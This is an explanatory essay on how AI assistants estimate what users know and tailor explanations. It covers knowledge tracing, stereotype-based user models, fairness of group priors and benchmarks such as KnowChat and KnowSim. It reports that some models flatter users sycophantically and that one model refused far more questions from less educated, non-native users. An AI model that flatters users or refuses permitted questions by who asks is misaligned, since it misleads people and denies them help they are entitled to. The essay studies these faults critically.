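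An overestimate alone doesn't prove sycophancy. GPT-4.1 greatly overestimated the chemistry students who thought aloud, even though it wasn't writing to them. To detect sycophancy, a researcher could keep the evidence of a user's knowledge fixed and change only how much the user seems to want praise. If the estimate rises as the user seems to want more praise, the increase is sycophantic. This test would apply the idea behind the Pander Score to a statement such as "this user understands indexes". The researcher could also compare the estimate the model gives the user with the one it gives a private grader, to see whether the second is more accurate.

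Stopping a model from agreeing with false claims may not stop it from flattering users. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the weights behind factual sycophancy also support overly positive feedback on users' work.

### What developers' guidelines cover

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave, and both treat sycophancy as a fault. According to Ye and colleagues, OpenAI presents it mainly as a failure to provide accurate information, so it focuses on the problem of models agreeing with users' positions. Anthropic presents it as a failure of character in someone the user trusts, which puts more emphasis on how the model treats the user as a person. Ye and colleagues conclude that neither company clearly addresses implicit sycophancy, such as leaving out an opposing view.

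A general rule against sycophancy doesn't determine how much weight to give an unverified claim of expertise. Shapira and colleagues leave that open, saying it depends on the stakes and on the role people want the system to play. Guo and colleagues suggest that an assistant for physicians should accept correction more readily than one for patients, who generally lack medical training.

A general-purpose assistant serves both groups, and the setting may be better evidence of a user's expertise than the user's claim. Suppose 80% of clinicians would mention their profession when asking about a drug, and 5% of other people would falsely claim it. In a hospital system where 95% of users are clinicians, nearly everyone who makes the claim is telling the truth. On a public website where 2% of users are clinicians, about three in four people who make the claim are not clinicians.

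## Group averages, stereotypes and unequal treatment

An assistant has no evidence yet about a new user, so it has to start from a group average, such as the share of clinicians among a website's users. Problems arise if the average comes from the wrong group, or if the assistant still bases its answers on that average after the user has given better evidence.

### Stereotypes as a technique

Early designers used "stereotype" as a neutral technical term. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, described Grundy, a program that recommended novels as a librarian would. A stereotype in Grundy was a list of characteristics that tend to go together, each with a confidence rating from 0 to 1000. The stereotype of a sports person, for example, included a taste for thrills, rated 700, and a dislike of romance, rated 500.

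In one session, a user typed the name John Greene, and Grundy activated its stereotype of a man and its stereotype of people in general. The general stereotype had such low confidence ratings that almost anything could override it. Grundy then asked him for words that described him. From "Jewish" it inferred that he was politically liberal and interested in religious questions, and it recommended a novel about a woman who nearly becomes a nun. When he turned the book down, Grundy asked him about its reasons for choosing it, starting with those that had the lowest confidence ratings. He said he wasn't interested in man's relationship to God, so Grundy corrected that assumption and kept the others.

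Grundy could do this because it stored each belief with its source. It also adjusted the stereotypes. At first, its stereotype for men predicted a taste for fast, suspenseful books, but the men who used it were mostly intellectuals who also liked philosophical novels, so Grundy revised the stereotype to match.

Rich tested Grundy on 23 people. They said they might like 72% of its suggestions (102 of 141), compared with 47% of books picked at random (54 of 114). The user models did better than chance, but the test doesn't show that they did better than recommending the same popular novels to everyone.

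David Chin's KNOME, from the 1980s, estimated what people knew about the Unix operating system. It sorted users into novices, beginners, intermediates and experts, and facts by difficulty, from simple to esoteric. Chin could then state which kinds of facts each kind of user probably knew, without an entry for every user and command. An expert should know all the simple facts, so a question about a simple command was evidence that the user was not an expert. Once KNOME had direct evidence that a user knew a particular fact, it used that evidence instead of the prediction from the user's level.

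Both sets of levels are based on the assumption that people learn easy things before hard ones. Kobsa (1993), in *User Modeling*, doubted that this was justified, citing a 1987 study by Sutcliffe and Old. They found that users' familiarity with operating system commands came in clusters of related knowledge, not in levels of expertise. Someone who runs backups every night may know several difficult commands for that job and none of the simple ones for editing text. A system built on levels would wrongly treat this person's record as contradictory.

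### What a group prior does

Suppose an assistant's users fall into two groups of equal size, and 60% of the first and 20% of the second know how indexes work. The assistant uses these figures as its priors and stops explaining the basics once its estimate for a user reaches 0.8. The guess and slip rates are 0.30 and 0.05, as in the database course, and nobody learns anything during the conversation.

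| Right answers in a row | User from the first group | User from the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The first user passes after one right answer and the second after three. Each right answer multiplies a user's odds by 3.2, so after the same number of right answers, the first user's odds are still six times the second's. Their probabilities get closer, though, because both approach 1.

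The group priors are perfectly calibrated. The obvious alternative, a prior of 0.4 for everyone, has its own drawback. The next table shows how many right answers in a row each policy requires, and how many of the users who pass actually know about indexes.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Group priors: right answers needed | 1 | 3 |
| Group priors: passing users who have the skill | 83% | 89% |
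| Common prior: right answers needed | 2 | 2 |
| Common prior: passing users who have the skill | 94% | 71% |

With the common prior, people who give the same answers get the same treatment, but more than a quarter of those who pass in the second group still need the explanation. With group priors, the error rates are similar, but someone in the second group who has the skill must give three right answers to pass. More evidence reduces the conflict. If everyone needed three right answers, 98% of those who passed in the first group and 89% in the second would have the skill, though most of the first group would sit through explanations they didn't need.

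### When the evidence never arrives

The second user catches up only by answering three questions, and an assistant that simplifies its replies when its estimate is low can take away the chance to do so. If it never mentions query plans, a user who understands them has no reason to bring them up, and the estimate stays at 0.20 throughout the conversation.

Easy questions have nearly the same effect. Raising the estimated probability that a user knows a skill from 0.20 to 0.80 means multiplying the odds by 16, and three right answers to ordinary questions are enough to do that. But if the questions nearly give the answer away, so that each right answer multiplies the odds by only about 1.06, it takes 52 right answers.

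The records of these conversations would seem to confirm the prior. A developer reading them would find that people in the second group rarely showed knowledge of indexes, and might even lower the prior. Rich saw the beginnings of this in Grundy. Early inferences influenced which questions the program asked next, so they ended up counting for more than later ones, even though the program gave them no formal priority.

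### Treating everyone as average

In 2019, Doroudi and Brunskill simulated the opposite fault, in which a tutoring program ignores real differences between learners. Slow learners had a 5% chance of learning a skill from each exercise, and fast learners had a 30% chance. Nobody knew the skill at the start, and the guess and slip rates were both 20% for everyone. When the researchers fitted BKT to a mixture of the two groups, it gave a learning rate of about 10%, which is too high for the slow learners and too low for the fast ones.

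Then 5,000 students of each kind practised until the program marked the skill as mastered. Extra exercises are those that students did after they had learned the skill.

| Rule for stopping | Slow learners passed without the skill | Fast learners passed without the skill | Extra exercises, slow | Extra exercises, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT, one model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
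| BKT, the correct model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

The single model too readily counts a slow learner's lucky guesses as learning. Counting right answers in a row requires no model, but it still applies one standard of evidence to people who learn at different speeds. Even so, BKT was far fairer than giving every student the same amount of practice. A fixed course would have needed about 46 extra exercises per student to make the gap between the groups as small as BKT did.

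A program doesn't usually know who learns slowly, so it would be hard to sort students into groups, even though the second row seems to support doing so. Correct groups may not be enough either. In the same study's simulation of gradual learners, fitting a separate model to each group still left slow learners 11 percentage points less likely to get the next exercise right when the program passed them.

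Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, proposed a way to adapt without labeling anyone in advance. Their model starts by treating a student as equally likely to be a slow or a fast learner, and revises this after every answer:

new odds of "fast" = old odds × (chance of these answers from a fast learner / chance of these answers from a slow learner)

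Suppose a student gets the first exercise on a skill wrong and the next two right. With Doroudi and Brunskill's values, a fast learner would do this about 20% of the time and a slow learner about 6%. The pattern is 3.2 times as likely for a fast learner, so the probability that the student is one rises from 50% to 76%. The same pattern on a second skill raises it to 91%. The estimate of mastery is the average of the fast-learner and slow-learner models' estimates, weighted by these probabilities.

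Here is how the methods compared when the program had 20 skills to teach:

| Model used | Slow: skills learned | Slow: exercises | Fast: skills learned | Fast: exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 94.5% | 467 | 99.7% | 170 |
| The correct model for each group | 97.6% | 493 | 97.2% | 121 |
| Revised from the student's own answers | 96.7% | 493 | 96.7% | 120 |

By the end, the model that learned about each student did almost as well as one that was given the student's group from the start. It also worked fairly well for students of intermediate speed, a third group that its designers had left out. But when there was only one skill to teach, it hardly differed from the model used for everyone. Conversations with an assistant are usually closer to the one-skill case, unless the assistant remembers earlier conversations.

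### Models that look fair

A developer who checks for unfairness by comparing a model's accuracy across groups can be badly misled. Tschiatschek and colleagues simulated two groups with different guess and learning rates and found a single BKT model with almost the same AUC for both, 0.672 and 0.673. When they used it to decide when to stop teaching, one group learned 29% of the skills and the other 75%. With the correct model for each group, the AUCs were unequal, 0.739 and 0.671, but both groups learned about 96% of the skills.

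The apparently fair model failed because of its parameter values. Its learning rate was 0.65, its guess rate 0.1 and its slip rate 0.4. For those guess and slip rates, van de Sande's limit on the learning rate is 0.56, and above it wrong answers can raise the estimate of a student's knowledge. Under this model, a student who got the first six exercises wrong would pass. Few developers would knowingly use such a model, but they would not detect the problem by comparing AUCs.

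The differences are smaller in real data. In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues examined two years of records from 8,549 students who used the mathematics tutor MATHia. They estimated reading ability from students' behaviour in an introductory lesson and compared roughly the weakest quarter of readers with everyone else.

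| 2021–22 | Weaker readers | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| BKT's average prediction | 70.8% | 75.2% |

The model overestimated the weaker readers and underestimated the others, each by about two percentage points. One would expect this from a model that treats everyone as closer to average than they are.

Some skills showed much larger gaps. On applying exponents, the model predicted success for weaker readers 26 percentage points less often. Even among students with the same result, the gap averaged 18 points. A calibrated model can produce such a gap when the groups really do differ, as the group priors for indexes did, so the gap alone does not prove bias. Stinar and colleagues acknowledge that no model can satisfy every definition of fairness when the underlying rates differ.

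The researchers tried a standard remedy, giving some training records more weight than others, but it changed almost nothing. Their more promising suggestion is to treat reading as a separate skill. A student who misreads a word problem about exponents would then get a lower estimate for reading, but not necessarily for exponents. An assistant could likewise estimate a user's English separately from their knowledge of databases.

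### The dispute over demographic data

If groups differ, a model might predict better by using race, gender or family income directly. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2023) reviews the arguments about doing this, mainly in systems that predict which students will drop out of school or college.

Supporters of including demographic data say that discrimination can lead to different outcomes for otherwise identical students, and that no other information will then explain the difference. One study found that models predicted college grades substantially better when they took race into account. Yu and colleagues found little gain in accuracy but still favoured including demographic data, arguing that leaving it out could amount to a "colorblind" ideology that hides structural disadvantage.

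Baker and colleagues reply that the evidence on accuracy is mixed, and that in some studies demographic data made predictions worse. A school can't change a student's background, so a warning based on it gives teachers little to act on. Such a warning may also carry the biases of past decisions into new ones. They conclude that developers should use demographic data to check whether a model is fair, not as an input to the model.

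Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Demographic Features and their Connection to Performance, Predictions, and Fairness*, used four datasets to test the effect of removing demographic data from models. Accuracy usually didn't fall, although the models did rely on the demographic data when they had it. Removing it didn't always eliminate the differences between groups.

Their explanation depends on how group membership affects the outcome. Suppose a model predicts who will get into graduate school. If admissions committees favour men, removing gender makes the model less accurate, but the lost accuracy came from reproducing the committees' bias. If instead the bias is in letters of recommendation, which tend to praise men for ability and women for compassion, a model that uses the letters as input will reproduce that bias even if gender is not an input.

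The second case is more relevant to an assistant, which may not know a user's background but always sees how the user writes. An assistant can also do without demographic data more easily than a school can, because a school is trying to predict what will happen to a student years later, while an assistant is judging whether someone understands a topic such as indexes. A single specific remark about indexes can be better evidence of that than anything in the person's background. Demographic records also pose a privacy risk because they can identify people, as *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions* points out.

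### Unequal answers from language models

In 2024, Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara of MIT added short biographies of imaginary users before factual questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all now long out of date, answered less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or limited English. Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer about 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with under 4% without a biography. The right answer to a factual question doesn't depend on who is asking, so adapting to the user can't justify these differences.

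Those biographies stated the user's background outright. *Reading Between the Prompts*, by Vera Neplenbroek, Arianna Bisazza and Raquel Fernández (2025), examined what models infer when the background isn't stated. The researchers wrote artificial conversations that contained stereotypical cues, then tested the models' answers and internal representations. The models inferred demographic characteristics from the cues, and for several groups the inference persisted after the user had explicitly claimed a different identity. GUMS, a 1980s system that Kobsa describes, would have handled this better, because it abandoned a stereotype as soon as a new fact about the user contradicted one of the stereotype's definite claims, and fell back on a more general stereotype.

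The most recent large experiment, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), concerns fluency in English. The researchers took real requests for writing help that people had made to chatbots in Chinese, such as drafting a message or summarizing an argument. They had a language model translate each request into English several times, at different levels of skill. The translations varied separately in content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation), each on a scale of 1 to 4. The researchers gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, and another model scored the replies from 1 to 5.

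A one-point improvement in one aspect of the prompt went with an improvement of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the reply, while making a model ten times larger went with an improvement of about 0.21. On the most influential aspect, replies to prompts at the top of the scale should therefore be about 0.4 points better than replies to prompts at the bottom, or twice the improvement that went with the larger model. The models rarely copied users' spelling and grammar mistakes, though their replies tended to match the prompts in vocabulary and organization.

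It isn't clear how much of this is unfair treatment of the same request. "Content" covers how relevant and well developed the ideas are, so a prompt with a low content score may have given the model less to work with. Human readers rated the translations 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, which is good, but some details may have been lost. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still went with better replies. Organization made almost no difference, and better grammar went with slightly worse replies.

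The experiment also doesn't show that the models judged less fluent users to be less knowledgeable. The models might have misunderstood the requests, or matched the style of the prompt without forming any view of the person. The Brazilian administrator who writes that "the bank is slow" would get a worse answer in any of these cases, but a model that misunderstood him should ask what he meant, while one that underestimated his knowledge needs a better prior.

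### What should set the prior

For an assistant, the best sources of a prior are facts with a direct connection to the skill:

| Information | Reasonable use |
|---|---|
| Where the assistant is running, such as a hospital's internal system | Set the prior from tests of the people who use it there |
| A job or course the user mentions | Raise the prior for skills that the job or course requires |
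| Knowledge the user has shown of related topics | Raise the prior for skills that usually go with them |
| Fluency in English | Choose simpler wording, but leave the estimate of subject knowledge alone |
| Name, gender, ethnicity or nationality | None |

Applying the last row will sometimes reduce accuracy. If the two groups in the index example were men and women, group priors would give better first estimates on average than a common prior. But the gain is short-lived. With group priors, a knowledgeable member of the first group needs one fewer question than with the common prior, and a knowledgeable member of the second group needs one more. If low estimates also lead to simpler replies, the disadvantage to the second group may never end.

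Inferring knowledge from a job title also relies on a group average, so the distinction between the rows isn't purely statistical. Part of the difference is that a database administrator needs to understand indexes to do the job, while having a particular name requires no such knowledge. The user also chose to mention the job, and can easily correct a wrong guess by adding that they started last week.

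The harder a user's behaviour would be to fake, the more quickly it should override the prior. Suppose the user with the low prior of 0.20 remarks, without prompting, that an index on the date column would slow down new orders slightly because the database has to update it each time. If only one in twenty people without the skill would say something like that, against 95% of those with it given the same opportunity, the remark multiplies the odds by 19. The estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.83, which is the same estimate a user who started at 0.60 reaches after one ordinary right answer, so the remark makes up for the whole difference between the groups.

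The assistant should then also revise anything else it inferred from the prior. Kobsa describes systems that recorded which assumptions depended on which others, so that when they dropped one, they could also drop any that depended only on it. Suppose an assistant took a user for a beginner and concluded that they had never seen a query plan and couldn't safely change the orders table. The remark about slower inserts is a reason to reconsider both conclusions.

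Developers can test for stereotyping by sending an assistant the same message many times, changing only the user's name or fluency, and comparing what the replies explain and leave out. They should also count how many correct remarks each simulated user must make before the assistant stops explaining the basics, because an assistant could give everyone the same first reply and still require more correct remarks from some users than from others.

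## Choosing how much to explain when the estimate is uncertain

An assistant has to reply before it can be sure what the user knows. It may explain something the user already understands, or leave out something the user needs. Whether it should include an explanation depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

Suppose a needless explanation of indexes costs the user 1 unit, mostly in reading time. A missing one costs 4, because the user may have to ask again or may apply the advice wrongly. If p is the probability that the user already understands indexes, then:

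expected cost of explaining = p × 1

expected cost of leaving it out = (1 − p) × 4

Leaving the explanation out is cheaper only when 4(1 − p) is less than p, so p must be above 4/5. With M as the cost of a missing explanation and N as the cost of a needless one, the general rule is:

leave it out if p > M / (M + N)

The assistant should skip the explanation only if the odds that the user knows the point are greater than M/N. In the earlier example, the user with the slow query claimed to be a database administrator, which raised the estimate to 0.73, or odds of 2.7 to 1. That is below the threshold of 4 to 1, so the assistant should still explain. One ordinary right answer would raise the odds to 8.6 to 1, and the assistant could then stop explaining.

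The Lisp tutor's mastery threshold of 0.95 makes sense if moving a student on without a skill does 19 times as much harm as setting a needless exercise, which is plausible when the next section builds on the current one. The ratio is rough, because each exercise also teaches and the tutor can reconsider after every answer. An assistant that used the same threshold would explain indexes even to users with a 94% chance of understanding them. Among those users, it would give nearly 16 people an explanation they didn't need for each one it helped.

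The ratio should change with the stakes. These costs are invented, but the order is realistic:

| What the assistant might explain | Missing : needless | Leave it out above |
|---|---|---|
| What "descending" means, when the user will see the sorted result at once | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |
| Why the customer index doesn't help | 4 : 1 | 0.80 |
| How to undo a change to the orders table | 19 : 1 | 0.95 |
| That a command deletes rows permanently | 999 : 1 | 0.999 |

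Length matters too, because a short explanation wastes little of an expert's time. If half a sentence about what an index does carries a penalty of 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.98. An assistant can therefore include brief definitions for almost everyone and consider whether the user needs an explanation only when it would be long.

A single choice about whether to explain depends only on the estimated probability that the user understands, not on how much evidence supports that estimate. An estimate of 0.73 leads to the same reply whether it comes from one claim or twenty answers, although the estimate from one claim gives more reason to ask the user first. Poor calibration does more damage than thin evidence. Suppose an unneeded explanation counts as a loss of 1 and a missing one as a loss of 9, and the assistant is 94% sure that each user in a group understands the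 point, when only 80% of them do. It will leave the explanation out, with an expected loss of 1.8 per user, when explaining would have reduced that to 0.8.

### When help gets in the way

A needless explanation takes time to read, and it may also hinder learning. Research on teaching has found that help that benefits novices can make more knowledgeable people learn less, a pattern called the expertise reversal effect.

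In a 1998 experiment, Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller taught trainees to read electrical wiring diagrams. Some studied diagrams with embedded explanatory text, and others studied the diagrams alone. At first the text helped a great deal. After intensive training, the trainees who had only the diagrams did better and rated the material as easier.

Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, reviewed this experiment and many later ones. The table gives the advantage of the first format in standard deviations, so a negative number means that it did worse:

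| Comparison | Novices | More knowledgeable learners |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagrams with text or without: fault-finding | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| Wiring diagrams with text or without: operation and troubleshooting | 1.67 | −0.44 |
| Worked examples or free exploration, for learning a database program | 0.91 | −0.31 |
| Definitions above difficult words or in a glossary at the end | 0.30 | −0.53 |

Kalyuga attributes the results in both columns to the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few new items at once. Without an explanation, novices have to search for a solution by trial and error, which leaves little capacity for learning. Experts who get an explanation have to match it against what they already know, which also takes effort.

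The samples were small (the novice comparison on wiring diagrams had 17 people), so the largest effects are probably overestimates. A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, extra support helped people with little prior knowledge by 0.51 standard deviations and set back people with a lot of prior knowledge by 0.43. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

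Those two averages are close in size. If learning were all that mattered, wrongly reducing support would be about 1.2 times as harmful as wrongly keeping it, and an assistant should reduce its support once p passed 0.54. The threshold in the database example is much higher, at 0.80, mainly because a user who misunderstands advice about a working database may also act on that misunderstanding.

Extra explanation may also harm experts less when they only want information. Kalyuga describes a study by McNamara and colleagues in which knowledgeable readers of a science text did better with a sparse version on questions that required inference or problem-solving. But on questions about what the text said, they did better with the fuller version, as novices did.

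Novices don't always benefit from help either. *Training for Coherence Formation When Learning From Text and Picture* tested a method for teaching people to connect text with pictures. The method had no overall benefit. On tests of recall, it helped only learners with enough prior knowledge, and it sometimes hindered the others. *Learning From Multiple Representations* suggests that people with a medium level of knowledge gain most from support, because they still need it and can understand it. For example, a label pointing to the "B-tree", a common structure for storing an index, is useless to someone who knows neither "B-tree" nor "index".

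If an explanation works for only a share q of the people who need it, leaving it out is better when the odds that the user already knows the material exceed 4q instead of 4. With q at one half, the threshold probability falls from 0.80 to 0.67. When q is low, though, it is usually better to explain something more basic. A user who doesn't know that a table consists of rows needs to learn that before anything about indexes.

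### Giving help or leaving room to try

When a user wants to learn, a complete answer also takes away the chance to practise. In the database comparison in the table, novices who explored the program by themselves learned less than those who studied worked examples, while people who already knew something about databases learned no less by exploring.

Tutors can reduce the conflict by showing a full solution first and then gradually leaving more steps to the student. *The worked-example effect* added such examples to a Cognitive Tutor, part of a family of programs that grew out of the Lisp tutor. In the first of two experiments, students took less time to reach about the same level of skill and understanding. Students also took less time in the second.

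An assistant could do the same for a user who is learning about databases. It could write the command for the first index, explain each part, and let the user write the next one. The user with a meeting at ten should get both commands.

### KnowChat: 705 conversations

*KnowSim*, published in August 2026, comes with KnowChat, a collection of 705 conversations between people and assistants that explained things in different ways. A ten-question test sorted the participants into novices, intermediates and advanced users. Each had three conversations about either competition mathematics problems or professional questions in fields such as education and psychology.

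For some participants, the researchers kept the model the same and varied its instructions:

| Strategy | What the instructions required |
|---|---|
| Adaptive | Judge the user's level again at every turn. Give a novice one idea in three or four sentences and an advanced user up to two ideas. When in doubt, assume a novice. |
| Comprehensive | Cover the full answer, its background and related ideas, in up to ten sentences. |
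| Socratic | Ask one question about the reasoning or give one short hint. Never give the full answer, even on request. |

Assuming the user is a novice when in doubt is reasonable if missing explanations do much more harm than needless ones. But the adaptive assistant also had to refuse to give a full walkthrough, even when the user clearly asked for one, so the study tested a form of tutoring more than ordinary assistance.

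The other participants used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all with the same simple tutoring instructions. These are the results for mathematics, with ratings from 1 to 10:

| Group | Knowledge gain | Fit to own level | Overload | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies: novice | 0.12 | 3.35 | 3.87 | 4.15 |
| Strategies: intermediate | 0.10 | 4.82 | 3.88 | 5.26 |
| Strategies: advanced | 0.04 | 5.87 | 3.21 | 6.05 |
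| Models: novice | 0.02 | 4.97 | 2.83 | 5.83 |
| Models: intermediate | 0.17 | 5.67 | 2.55 | 6.22 |
| Models: advanced | −0.15 | 6.53 | 2.61 | 7.05 |

In both groups, novices gave the explanations the lowest ratings for fit. On the professional questions, these ratings hardly varied by level, averaging 5.7 to 5.8 in the strategy group and 6.4 to 6.8 in the model group. The paper doesn't break down participants' results by both strategy and level, so it doesn't show whether novices did better with the adaptive assistant than with the comprehensive one.

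The negative gain for advanced users doesn't necessarily mean that the conversations confused them. The researchers divided each person's change in score by the improvement still available:

gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum − score before)

On a ten-point test, a drop from 9 to 8 counts as a gain of −1, while a drop from 2 to 1 counts as −0.125. One careless mistake by a strong participant can therefore cancel out the progress of several others.

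People who rated their conversations more highly tended to learn slightly less, with a correlation of −0.27 across 123 participants. The cause isn't clear. A good explanation may have felt like hard work, or people with less to learn may have enjoyed the conversations more. In either case, a developer who adjusted the level of explanation only to raise users' ratings could teach them less.

### KnowSim: simulated users

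KnowSim is a simulated user for testing assistants without recruiting people. It breaks the knowledge needed for a question into about 10 to 30 ideas and records which ones depend on others. The simulated user may be unaware of an idea, struggle with it, partly understand it or know it well. Novices start by knowing 10% of the ideas well, intermediates 55% and advanced users 80%.

After each reply, a language model judges how well the assistant explained each idea. A good explanation moves the user up one step on that idea, unless the user lacks another idea it depends on. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, by contrast, the learning rate is the same however good the teaching was.

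Too many unfamiliar ideas at once also slow the user down. Each idea adds to the user's mental load, L, with a weight of 1.75 if the user is unaware of it and 0.35 if the user knows it well. When L is above the user's capacity, C, progress shrinks by this factor:

1 / (1 + ((L − C)/C)²)

With 20 ideas, the capacity is 11. A reply that mentions ten ideas the user has never met creates a load of 17.5, which cuts progress to 74% of what it would have been. If the user knew all ten well, the load would be 3.5.

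The researchers checked the simulator on pairs of strategies or models that had produced noticeably different results for people. Its rankings matched the human results on 27 of 37 pairs in mathematics and 26 of 35 on the professional questions, while guessing would match on half. It agreed on 23 of 25 pairs for novices but did no better than chance for intermediate users in mathematics.

Several of these comparisons come from the same conversations, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would be. The simulator's advantage over simpler ones is also small. On overall quality, the only measure they shared, it agreed with people on 17 of 22 pairs (77%), while a simulator with a fixed profile of the user agreed on 16 (73%).

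The researchers then tested nine models on 60 questions at each level. These are three of the strongest, with knowledge gain counted in steps:

| Simulated user | Model | Knowledge gain | Overload (0 to 1) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | DeepSeek V4 | 15.5 | 0.945 | 6.50 |
| Novice | Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 0.882 | 7.80 |
| Novice | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2 | 0.875 | 8.39 |
| Intermediate | DeepSeek V4 | 5.7 | 0.835 | 7.53 |
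| Intermediate | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.6 | 0.807 | 8.39 |
| Intermediate | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 0.750 | 8.35 |
| Advanced | DeepSeek V4 | 0.5 | 0.890 | 7.74 |
| Advanced | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6 | 0.879 | 8.30 |
| Advanced | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7 | 0.873 | 7.96 |

The best model depends on the user's level. DeepSeek taught novices the most but overloaded them more than Claude and Gemini did. Gemini taught advanced users the most but ranked sixth of the nine models with novices. Averaged over all the measures, Claude ranked first for intermediate users and Gemini for advanced ones, and the two tied with a smaller Gemini model for novices. The reversal is small, though, because only a fifth of a step separates DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini for advanced users.

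That gap is small partly because the simulation ends a conversation when the user knows at least 80% of the ideas well. Advanced users start at about 80%, so many of their conversations probably ended almost at once. The paper instead attributes advanced users' small gains to the simulator not modeling feelings such as boredom and frustration.

The starting levels also affect the most striking result, a count of how each explanation turned out. For novices, 65% of explained ideas were wasted because the user lacked a prerequisite or was already overloaded. For advanced users, 89% of explained ideas were ones they already knew well, but an assistant choosing ideas at random would also have repeated known ones about 80% of the time.

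Simulated users are also more thorough than people. In mathematics, they engaged with 71% to 78% of the ideas, compared with 48% to 56% for people, who skip what they don't care about. Simulated users also never forget anything during a conversation. The researchers choose the level the simulator starts from, so it doesn't test whether an assistant can work out a real user's level. They warn against using the simulator as a substitute for studies with people.

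### Do replies match the user?

Some evidence from real use suggests that assistants already adjust the level of their replies to the user. Anthropic (2026) analyzed a million Claude conversations from November 2025, using Claude to estimate how many years of education a reader would need to understand each user's prompts and Claude's replies. The average for prompts and the average for replies had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 49 US states and Washington, DC. Anthropic concluded that Claude tends to give sophisticated replies only when users write sophisticated prompts.

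That may be true, but a correlation between country averages can't show it. Here are three imaginary countries with two users each:

| | Years needed for prompts | Average | Years needed for replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10 and 14 | 12 | 13 and 11 | 12 |
| Country B | 12 and 16 | 14 | 15 and 13 | 14 |
| Country C | 14 and 18 | 16 | 17 and 15 | 16 |

The averages match perfectly, so their correlation is 1. But in every country, the user with the more sophisticated prompt gets the simpler reply, and the correlation across all six users is only 0.13.

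Real countries could show a similar pattern because their users ask about different things. In Anthropic's data, prompts and replies about software development both took about 13.8 years of education to understand, while those about everyday life took between 9.1 and 9.4. A country with many programmers would have high averages for both prompts and replies, even if Claude did not adjust its replies to how each person wrote.

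In Anthropic's report, the relationship between prompt sophistication and task success depended on which groups were compared. Countries with more sophisticated prompts had lower success rates, but US states with more sophisticated prompts had higher ones. The pattern among the states disappeared after Anthropic controlled for other factors. A developer couldn't use either result to predict whether rewording one person's prompt would change how well Claude did the task.

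A high correlation between the reading levels of prompts and replies also doesn't mean the replies are at the right level. If every reply needed three more years of education than its prompt, the correlation would be 1 and many users would struggle. A prompt's reading level also doesn't reliably show the user's own level, since experts can ask simple questions and beginners can paste in difficult ones.

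To learn whether Claude adapts to individuals, researchers would have to word the same request in different ways and compare the replies. Zhou and colleagues did this with other models, and the replies tended to match the prompts' vocabulary.

### Answers that suit several levels

An assistant that can't tell which explanation a user needs can often write an answer that works for several kinds of user. For the slow query, the reply could begin with the command that adds an index on the date column, then explain in one sentence that the existing index is sorted by customer, so it can't help the database find rows by date. Users who want to know how indexes work could read a separate section with a clear heading.

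An expert can stop after the command. To see when this layout is worth using, suppose that skipping the optional section costs an expert 0.2 and that finding and reading it costs a novice 0.5. With the earlier costs of 1 and 4, the expected costs at an estimate of 0.73 are:

| Reply | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Full explanation in the main text | 0.73 |
| No explanation | 1.08 |
| Optional explanation | 0.28 |

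With these penalties, the optional explanation is the best choice for any estimate between 0.38 and 0.95, so an assistant that wrote this way would seldom need a precise estimate.

Novices may not realize that they need the optional part of the layered answer. If half of them skip it and suffer the full loss of 4, their average loss rises from 0.5 to 2.25. The layered answer is then best only when the probability that the user already knows the material is between 0.74 and 0.90. At 0.73, the full explanation is slightly better.

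In the glossary experiments, university students understood a text better when the definitions were in a separate glossary, but fifth-graders did better when each definition stood directly above the difficult word. Kalyuga also reports that letting learners control their own instruction has harmed learning more often than it has helped, and that it works best for people who already know the subject.

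The main text should therefore contain everything a novice needs to use the answer safely, with short definitions inside the sentences. The optional part can cover how the database stores an index or when to combine two columns in one index. A label such as "Why the customer index didn't help" is more useful than "Technical details" because it lets novices recognize a question they have.

### What should stay the same

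The user's estimated expertise should affect how much the assistant explains, but not how truthful it is. An assistant can tell a beginner that an index usually speeds up searches on its column and leave out the exceptions. It shouldn't say that an index makes every query faster, which is simpler but false. If the assistant is unsure whether its advice will work, both the beginner and the expert need to know that.

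Serious warnings should stay too. In some database systems, adding an index stops the table from accepting new orders until the index is built. If an unexpected stoppage is 500 times as bad as having to read one sentence of warning, then under the rule the assistant would keep the warning unless it was more than 99.8% sure that the user knew about the danger.

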